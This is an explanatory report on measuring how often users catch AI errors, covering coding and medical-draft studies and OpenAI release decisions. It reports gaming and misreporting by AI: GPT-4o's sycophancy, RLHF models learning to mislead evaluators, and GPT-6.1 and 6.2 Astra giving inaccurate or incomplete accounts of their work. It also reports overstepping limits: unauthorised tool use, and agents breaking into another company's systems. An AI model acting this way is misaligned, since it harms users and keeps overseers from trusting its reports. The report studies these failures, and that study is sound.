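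Before training, the simulated user was worse than the free-text benchmark at predicting which questions people would get wrong, even though the benchmark involved no conversation. Like the simulated patients in Bean's trial, it made too few of the mistakes people make, and it answered far more questions perfectly than real users did. Training corrected much of this. For Llama, though, the trained version's correlation was only slightly better than the benchmark's, and its predictions for a single question were still off by 15 to 17 points on average.

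The test used new questions but the same five subjects and the same two models. Before releasing a new model, a developer would want to know how people will do with it, but Chang and colleagues did not test the method on a model that nobody outside the company had used. The developer would also need to collect real conversations before training a simulator, so the method could reduce the number of user studies but not replace the first one.

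### RealHumanEval: better scores and faster programmers

The evidence for relying on benchmarks is better in programming. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with higher scores on coding benchmarks make programmers more productive. Their 243 participants, mostly computer science students, worked either without a model or with one of seven models from the Code Llama and GPT families. Three of the models completed code as the participant typed, and four answered questions in a chat window. Participants had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as they could from a pool of 17. The models received a task's description only if the participant typed it in.

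People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. GPT-3.5 users took 78 seconds less, Code Llama 34b users 64 seconds less and GPT-4o users 60 seconds less. Users of Code Llama 7b, the weakest model on the benchmarks, took 10 seconds more. Only the reduction with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no group completed significantly more tasks than the people working without a model. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that 35 minutes was too short for a difference in the number of completed tasks to appear.

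The gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. Among the chat models, Code Llama 34b scored 19% higher than the 7b version on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.3% figure runs from 11% slower to 25% faster, so a sizeable benefit remains possible. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's, though Mozannar and colleagues added GPT-4o later and did not assign people to it at random alongside the other models.

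The benefit also depended on the kind of task. Participants with a model spent about 26% less time on data manipulation and 17% less on editing existing code, but 11% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but the models may have helped least with the problems taken from the benchmark.

Users' preferences were a worse guide to performance than the benchmark. People accepted 5% of the code completions from Code Llama 34b and 9% of those from the 7b version, and they rated the 34b models as less helpful, although their users finished faster. Some complained that the suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and others found the chat replies slow, at about 10 seconds instead of 5. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance*, a 2025 experiment on checking whether software had aligned medical images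 correctly, participants trusted the AI system more when it explained its verdicts, but they were right in 68% of cases with explanations and 71% without.

RealHumanEval does not measure how often programmers overlooked faulty suggestions. Participants could run tests on their code, and a task counted as complete only when the code passed a further set of hidden tests. Someone using an AI system to summarise a contract has no comparable automatic test for errors in the summary.

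More recent work confirms that users can do better than a single-question benchmark implies. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. An assistant searched the manual and answered using a small, medium or large Llama model. With all three models, people were more accurate than the assistant was on its own when asked the original question once. They could rephrase the question or open the manual themselves, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from catching the assistant's mistakes. Participants rated usability and satisfaction similarly across the models.

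### When the model is usually better than its checker

In ChatBench, users improved on the weaker model more often than on the stronger one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined what people can add when the model clearly outperforms them. It compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 420 non-experts on tasks that included finding facts, reading long texts, answering graduate-level science questions and judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

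On 952 test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of three people working without it was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so always choosing correctly between the two answers would have corrected less than a third of the model's errors. Xu and colleagues chose between the answers by comparing how confident the model and the people were, which raised accuracy to 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. On the transcripts, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

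Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for items on which the model was least confident. Individual accuracy on these 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the clear benefit came from items that the model had answered correctly.

| Items | Unaided people | People shown the model's two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
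| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

People adopted a suggestion in 77% of cases when the model was right and in 61% when it was wrong. If every other case counts as a rejection, they rejected 39% of the wrong suggestions and 23% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, not much better than the rough estimate of 0.3 for Bean's trial. This estimate is crude too, because each person saw two suggestions, and the second could be right when the model's main answer was wrong. Experts might have done better, and a product that is usually right would show users far fewer errors than these difficult items did.

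A second form of assistance used the same model but split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer the ones the model was unsure about. When the model had answered an item correctly, this method led to the right answer in only 35.8% of cases, compared with 60.9% for people who saw the two answers. It failed on every transcript that tested for deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini's benchmark score was the same whichever interface people used, so a developer could not have used it to decide which one to release.

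A larger study from October 2026 suggests that assistance can also make people worse at correcting a model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Majority answers from unaided people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right. Sonnet got 34.7% of the items wrong, so the loss lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, while the gain raised it by 4.8.

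With a different form of assistance based on Google's Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong still fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the changes. The advice people saw also did not always match the answer the model gave when tested alone. Even so, both studies show why a team should report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a position paper, argues that safety tests should measure how often human and AI errors coincide, because the most dangerous failures occur when people defer to a wrong output.

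### How far detection can fall before a better model does more harm

The premise that fewer errors mean less harm, whatever users do, is false as a general rule, but it takes a large drop in detection to reverse the benefit of a much more accurate model. If the old version has error rate e₁ and detection rate d₁, and the new version has e₂ and d₂, the new version lets through fewer errors when

e₂ / e₁ < (1 − d₁) / (1 − d₂)

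In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign of failure. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a task in which the agent had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a more reliable version of a product lowered detection from 50% to 9% in the same way, its error rate would have to be about 45% lower just to keep undetected errors at the same level. The second rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 defects, and the experiment compared moments within a session, not two versions of a product. Still, the result suggests it is risky to assume that users will stay equally alert as failures become rarer.

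### Decisions that benchmark scores can still settle

A benchmark can rule out weak candidates before anyone recruits participants. If a team tolerates undetected errors in 1% of outputs and has good reason to think users will never catch more than 90% of errors, it can reject any system with an error rate above 10% in use. A system below 1% passes without a user test, as long as the benchmark reflects real use. Between 1% and 10%, the team has to measure how many errors users catch. In RealHumanEval, a benchmark screen would have removed Code Llama 7b, which saved its users no time. But the screen should match how people will use the product. In the letter-only test, Llama scored 43% on elementary maths, while people using it got 86% to 90% right.

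Benchmarks are also well suited to catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the last one on some tasks. The team can run the same tasks with the same settings after every change, at little cost. A sudden drop in the score is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how the score relates to harm. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that nothing has gotten worse, because the new version may make the same number of errors but word them more convincingly.

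Comparing versions by score works best when the interface, the users and the kinds of error stay the same and the difference in scores is large. ChatBench and RealHumanEval both support this, since models with clearly better scores generally helped people more. When scores are close, a test with people can change the decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. That difference could matter far more than the 0.3 points to a company that pays its reviewers.

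## Two OpenAI release decisions: GPT-4o in April 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well on benchmarks and with a small group of real users, then withdrew it within days. The case shows that a test with users can mislead as badly as a benchmark if it records only what they like. In September 2026, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra from public release, partly because of how the model reported its own work, which affects how easily users can find its errors.

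### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the first decision in unusual detail. The company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

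The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

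### What the checks measured

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (benchmarks) | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure mentioned |
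| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It was also developing tests for deception and for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. No pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

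The expert testers did not mention sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague objection from some of its staff. It released the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The choice is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a company that held back an update whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. But because nobody had set a limit for sycophancy in advance, the testers could not point to a criterion that the update had failed. The account leaves out how many testers objected, how large the A/B test was, how long it lasted, and whether anyone recorded the objections in writing.

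A benchmark for sycophancy might well have caught the problem, because investigators don't need users to test whether a model praises a bad plan. The case therefore supports broader benchmarks. It also shows that testing with users does not help if investigators ask them the wrong question.

### Why approval does not show whether users notice errors

A user who misses an error has no reason to click thumbs-down. The number of complaints therefore depends on how often the model errs, how often users notice, and how often those who notice report the error.

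complaint rate = error rate × detection rate × share of noticed errors that users report

Suppose the old version of a product makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. Users notice 30 of them and click thumbs-down for half of those, producing 15 complaints. The new version also makes 50 errors, but its errors are more convincingly worded, so users notice only 10 and complain about 5. Complaints fall by two-thirds, while unnoticed errors double from 20 to 40. An A/B test that counted complaints would favour the new version.

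People can also give a thumbs-up to an inaccurate answer because they like what it says. Someone with a flawed business plan may reward an answer that praises it, and they have little reason to check the praise because it confirms what they already believed. Preferences between two answers have the same problem, and so do usage patterns, since a person who never notices the errors will probably keep using the product.

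The A/B test of the April update was not fully independent of the model's training either. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then counted the same kind of rating as evidence that the model was ready. A model trained on user approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

Short-term feedback may also have played a part. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on this feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, users may like compliments at first but find them annoying after several conversations.

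The ratings are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a rise in complaints is a good reason to investigate. A fall is much weaker evidence, because it can mean either fewer errors or less alert users. User feedback was also among the signals staff were watching when they decided to withdraw the update, but excessive flattery is easier to notice than a wrong date in a long summary.

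### Wen and colleagues: higher approval without more correct answers

The year before the GPT-4o update, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), measuring approval and accuracy separately. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly.

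The experiment used two tasks. In the first, a version of Meta's Llama 2 answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging and earned more for correct judgements.

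The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using judgements collected for this task and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

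| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs they rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

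Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three cases. The detection rate in the last column, calculated here as 100% minus the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, fell by 18 to 24 percentage points. These rates overstate how often evaluators noticed errors, because an evaluator who was only 50% confident in an output counted as rejecting it. For the reading model trained on task judgements, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

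Lack of effort does not seem to explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the original and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the original model's typically failed the first.

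*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Neither model could therefore learn which answers were correct, but the reading model could still learn to sound persuasive. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

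Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using the full passages and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while giving worse answers. The problem also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, although that model learned very little. They also found that the programming training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considered limited information part of a realistic design, but the 2024 paper did not mention it.

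The reanalysis reran only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The evaluators in the original study did have the reading passages, so the flaws mainly affect the explanation of how the models became persuasive. The original experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to notice. But it is still evidence that one version of a model can win more approval than another even though it is no more accurate and people catch its errors less often.

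Chandna and colleagues also do not dispute the general risk. They distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which the 2024 experiment was meant to represent, and feedback from a product's own users, which they say has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update came from the product's own users.

### OpenAI's promised changes and its later system cards

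In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that can block it
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better test whether models follow its published principles of behaviour
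- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The first promise was the most significant because OpenAI said it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even if A/B tests looked good. Under that policy, the testers' objection would have had a formal role in April 2025. But a commitment to consider hallucination before a launch is weaker than a release criterion with a stated limit.

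OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with major models, show partial progress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes new blocking evaluations of alignment, or whether a model acts as its developer intends. A model must undergo these before OpenAI's staff can use it widely as a coding agent, which does programming work largely on its own, so the evaluations come at an earlier stage than public release. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training and thresholds after a security incident in July 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems.

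The same card has sections on hallucinations and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, as well as a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. No heading in its first nine sections mentions sycophancy or users' reliance on wrong answers, although a test of either could appear under a broader heading. The card also reports on "emotional reliance" among users under 18, which means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, not acceptance of its mistakes.

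One subsection on hallucinations is titled "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". If those cases are errors that users reported, as the title suggests, they include only errors that somebody noticed, just as thumbs-down ratings do. A model could improve on all of them and still make mistakes that nobody reports.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

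*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking permission. Both articles are based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage.

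The model was less prone than its predecessors to what Jain called "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. A team needs release criteria for both, because a criterion that covered only unauthorised actions could favour a model that does very little, and one that covered only finished tasks could favour a model that ignores its limits. The team also needs accurate reports from the model to know what users will see of either kind of failure.

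In September 2026, unlike in April 2025, formal tests had given OpenAI reasons to stop. The decision is good evidence that deception can now block a launch, but it does not show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to stop when a tester is uneasy and all the measurements look good.

### How an inaccurate report hides an error

A chatbot user can read the whole answer, but an agent may edit dozens of files or work through several websites and then summarise the result in a paragraph. For many users, that summary is the main evidence of what happened. If the agent reports that all the tests passed when it skipped two of them, the user sees nothing on the screen to suggest a problem.

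In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that accurate reporting includes telling the user about actions the system could not complete. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that effective oversight becomes much harder without an accurate account.

If an agent discloses fewer of its failures, undetected errors can rise sharply even if its work gets no worse. Suppose an agent leaves part of the work undone in 10% of tasks and discloses this in 90% of those cases. Users act on every disclosure. They also inspect 20% of the tasks that the agent reports as complete, and find any problem when they do. In 1,000 tasks, the agent leaves 100 unfinished and reports 10 of them as complete. Users find 2 of the 10 and miss 8. If the agent discloses only 60% of its failures and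 users still inspect 20% of the tasks reported as complete, it reports 40 unfinished tasks as complete and users miss 32. The undetected error rate rises from 0.8% to 3.2%.

A developer can benchmark honest reporting without users by comparing an agent's reports with a log of its actions. This doesn't measure the detection rate, because a user may overlook an admission in the last line of a long report, or stop reading warnings if every report contains several. The example assumes that users act on every admission, which only a test with people could check.

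### What is not public about the threshold

None of the statements and press reports described above gives the threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the tests OpenAI used or the model's scores. Barez pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms and called for independent oversight of such decisions. Baronchelli said that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. It is also unclear whether either problem alone would have stopped the launch. Nor is it clear whether OpenAI set the threshold before it saw the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied an existing release criterion or made a judgement afterwards.

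The next release makes the threshold harder to infer. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", in a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog review of the system card. OpenAI said it was investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

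OpenAI therefore released two models that were worse in this respect than the one already on the market, after holding back another partly because of how it reported its work. These decisions could be consistent if GPT-6.1 had a much larger problem, or if OpenAI gave more weight to its unauthorised actions. Whether they are consistent also depends on the form of the threshold. A 5% limit on reports that omit an obstacle would allow a rise from 2% to 4%, but a rule that no new model may be worse than the last would not.

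OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, describes the general procedure. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A board committee may oversee the decisions. The document explains who reviews a model, but not how many inaccurate reports the reviewers would accept.

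The usefulness of even a published threshold would depend on how well the tests predict behaviour in use. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its reports may be less accurate in ordinary work than in an evaluation. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to address the problems in GPT-6.1 by rewarding correct behaviour in training. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the cause. A similar risk arises when a company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings and then uses those ratings to approve its launch. One safeguard is to keep some tests out of training, and the GPT-6 Astra card now lists which of its alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training the model.

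## Planted errors in AI drafts: what physicians and writers caught

As far as OpenAI has said, neither of its two decisions depended on how many errors users catch. Researchers can measure this before a launch by planting errors. One group did so with a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages and that many US hospitals were already introducing.

Patients send these messages through a portal, a website or app connected to their medical record. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 a day, according to *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani's article about their experiments at the hospital group MedStar Health. A language model drafts a reply, and the physician sends it, edits it or writes a new one. This review is the main safeguard against a wrong draft. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more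 than 100 health systems use generative AI for clinicians' inboxes.

### Eighteen messages and four faulty drafts

The experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Biro, Ratwani and their co-authors recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained an error.

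| Error in the draft | What a physician had to do to catch it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Read the name closely |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Know the current guidance |
| Too little urgency about a possible blood clot | Compare the patient's symptoms with the advice |
| A child's possible diabetic ketoacidosis, treated as a stomach bug | Think of a diagnosis that the draft did not mention |

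In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, an error counted as caught only if the physician's edits removed it before the reply went out. A physician who recognised the ketoacidosis and intended to phone the family, but left the draft unchanged, would count as having missed it.

According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five caught the possible ketoacidosis, although the child had textbook symptoms. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error.

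Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would therefore overestimate how many errors its physicians catch.

Biro and Ratwani consider missing content harder to spot than incorrect content. The experiment with patient messages is too small to confirm this, because the number of physicians who missed each of the four errors varied by at most two. In a second experiment, two physicians edited 44 notes that software had drafted while listening to scripted consultations. The investigators found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, and the most common type was leaving out something the speakers had discussed.

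All 20 physicians worked with drafts, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations for the misses, including that people tend to monitor automated systems less closely as the systems become more reliable, and that physicians find it harder to think of other diagnoses once the draft has supplied one. Testing these explanations would require a second group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts.

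The article gives no false alarm rate for the other 14 drafts. Counting all edits to those drafts would not measure it, because a physician may reasonably make a correct draft shorter or warmer. Investigators would have to count only the edits that removed correct advice or introduced a mistake.

### The physicians' opinion of the drafts

After the task, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload, 75% that they were safe and 70% that they were accurate. Nineteen physicians had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

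Their opinions had some basis, because most of the drafts had no planted error, and drafts can save work even if some are wrong. But like the thumbs-up ratings for ChatGPT, these opinions could reflect only the problems people noticed.

The drafts would have met a release criterion that at least 70% of physicians consider them safe, but would have failed one that required physicians to correct at least half of the planted errors.

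### Estimating how many risky replies would reach patients

To calculate an undetected error rate, a team also needs to know how often drafts are wrong. An earlier experiment offers a rough figure. In *The effect of using a large language model* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and then draft the replies. Six radiation oncologists answered messages on their own, then edited GPT-4's drafts and assessed them. Each handled 26 cases, for a total of 156 assessments.

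Physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the case wrong or didn't convey it, as did two of the four drafts at MedStar.

If 7.1% of drafts are risky and physicians miss 65% to 75% of the errors, about 4.6% to 5.3% of all drafts would reach patients with a risky error in them. For a physician who answered 50 messages a day from such drafts, that would be two or three a day. There are several reasons not to treat this as an estimate for a real product:

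- The 7.1% is a share of assessments, not of messages. Two physicians assessed 56 of the cases and one assessed the other 44. With 156 assessments, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.
- The physicians could report only the risks that they noticed. If they overlooked errors as often as the physicians at MedStar did, the true share of risky drafts was higher.
- "Risky" has no fixed meaning. The physicians called the draft safe in 82.1% of cases, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the study took place. If every other draft counts as risky, the same calculation gives 11.6% to 13.4%.
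- The miss rate comes from four errors that the investigators selected for primary care, while the 7.1% covers whatever GPT-4 got wrong in invented cancer cases in 2023. Physicians may catch the typical error more or less often than those four.

The last problem would remain even with larger samples, because the formula works only if both rates refer to the same kind of error. Suppose that, of 100 drafts, five contain a misspelt word, which physicians catch 90% of the time, and one overlooks an emergency, which they catch 25% of the time. On average, 1.25 errors remain. A study that planted equal numbers of both kinds would find a detection rate of 57.5%, and applying that rate to all six errors would give about 2.6 remaining errors. The combined rate would also hide that most of the errors that remain are overlooked emergencies.

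Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on how drafts influence physicians. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the physicians' own replies. Agreement between physicians rose from 0.10 to 0.52 when they edited drafts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These changes may be improvements, since patients with the same problem should get similar advice, and the physicians may have kept the extra explanations because they found them useful. But if physicians follow the draft's advice instead of their own judgement, they will also agree with one another when the draft is wrong.

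### Changing the interface while keeping the errors the same

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of presenting a draft, which neither of the other experiments did. They tested cognitive forcing functions, features that make users stop and think before they can continue. The 214 participants were recruited through Prolific, about 71% from the UK and the rest from the US.

For each of five writing tasks, every participant reviewed a plan listing the steps the AI system would take and a draft based on that plan. GPT-4o had produced both in advance, so everyone saw the same text. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews included a wrong step, the plan for reorganising council minutes lacked an essential one, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant ones. The plans for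 a library notice and a persuasive essay had no planted error.

After reading the plan and draft, participants rated how ready the output was for use. They then saw one of four screens, depending on their group. One group only had to click "Proceed". The Assumptions group had to pick at least one step of the plan and identify the assumptions behind it. The What-if group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The fourth group did both exercises. Afterward, participants rated the output again and wrote feedback on it, and the investigators checked whether the feedback identified the planted error or reported an error that wasn't there.

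| Group | Participants | Missed errors | False alarms | Adjusted accuracy, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" button only | 60 | In between | Most | 52% |
| Assumptions | 45 | Fewest | Fewest | 33% |
| What-if | 50 | Most | Second most | 58% |
| Both exercises | 59 | In between | Second fewest | 42% |

The only statistically significant difference in missed errors was between the Assumptions and What-if exercises. The reported effect size implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless almost everyone or almost no one missed the errors. Differences in false alarms were not significant. Neither exercise differed significantly from the plain button in missed errors, so the data do not establish that Assumptions works better than no exercise, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it was the most effective at reducing overreliance.

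The last column contradicts that conclusion because it puts the Assumptions group last. Its figures come from a statistical model in the paper's appendix that adjusts for differences between tasks and people. The model may have counted wrong judgements as right and right ones as wrong. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives 67% for Assumptions, 58% for both exercises, 48% for the plain button and 42% for What-if, which matches the order the paper reports for unadjusted accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention a reversal, so the result needs confirmation.

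Dropout may also have affected the comparison. The groups began at about the same size, but 15 fewer people finished in the Assumptions group than in the group with the plain button. If the least patient participants quit because of the exercise, those who remained may have been better checkers to begin with.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such an exercise could help. Seven looked at the source material only after the AI system produced its plan and draft, and five focused on the draft rather than the plan. The exercises often led people to reread both the plan and the draft. One participant, who had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, went back to a step in the plan and realised that the system seemed to assume information that the source did not contain.

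Participants again did not rate the best design highest. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce the number of missed errors.

As in the study by Xu and colleagues, every version of the interface would have had the same benchmark score. If a product makes errors in 5% of its outputs and a different interface raises the detection rate from 45% to 60%, the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 2.75% to 2.0% without any change to the model. A later redesign could raise that share again, so a team needs to test the interface it plans to release and repeat the test if the review screen changes.

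For patient messages, the test would have to include the inbox, the patient's record and the buttons for using or discarding a draft. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends developing tools for portal messages on an isolated platform before connecting them to live records. Investigators can plant a dangerous error there without any risk that a patient receives it.

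The test should also record time. Clinicians using AI drafts answered messages about 20 seconds faster in data from New York University, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A compulsory exercise that took 30 seconds per message would more than cancel that saving, and physicians might start clicking through it. Biro and Ratwani suggest a lighter measure, highlighting critical details such as medication names. This could help physicians notice a misspelt drug name, but software cannot highlight a diagnosis that the draft leaves out.

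### Whether detection would be better in practice

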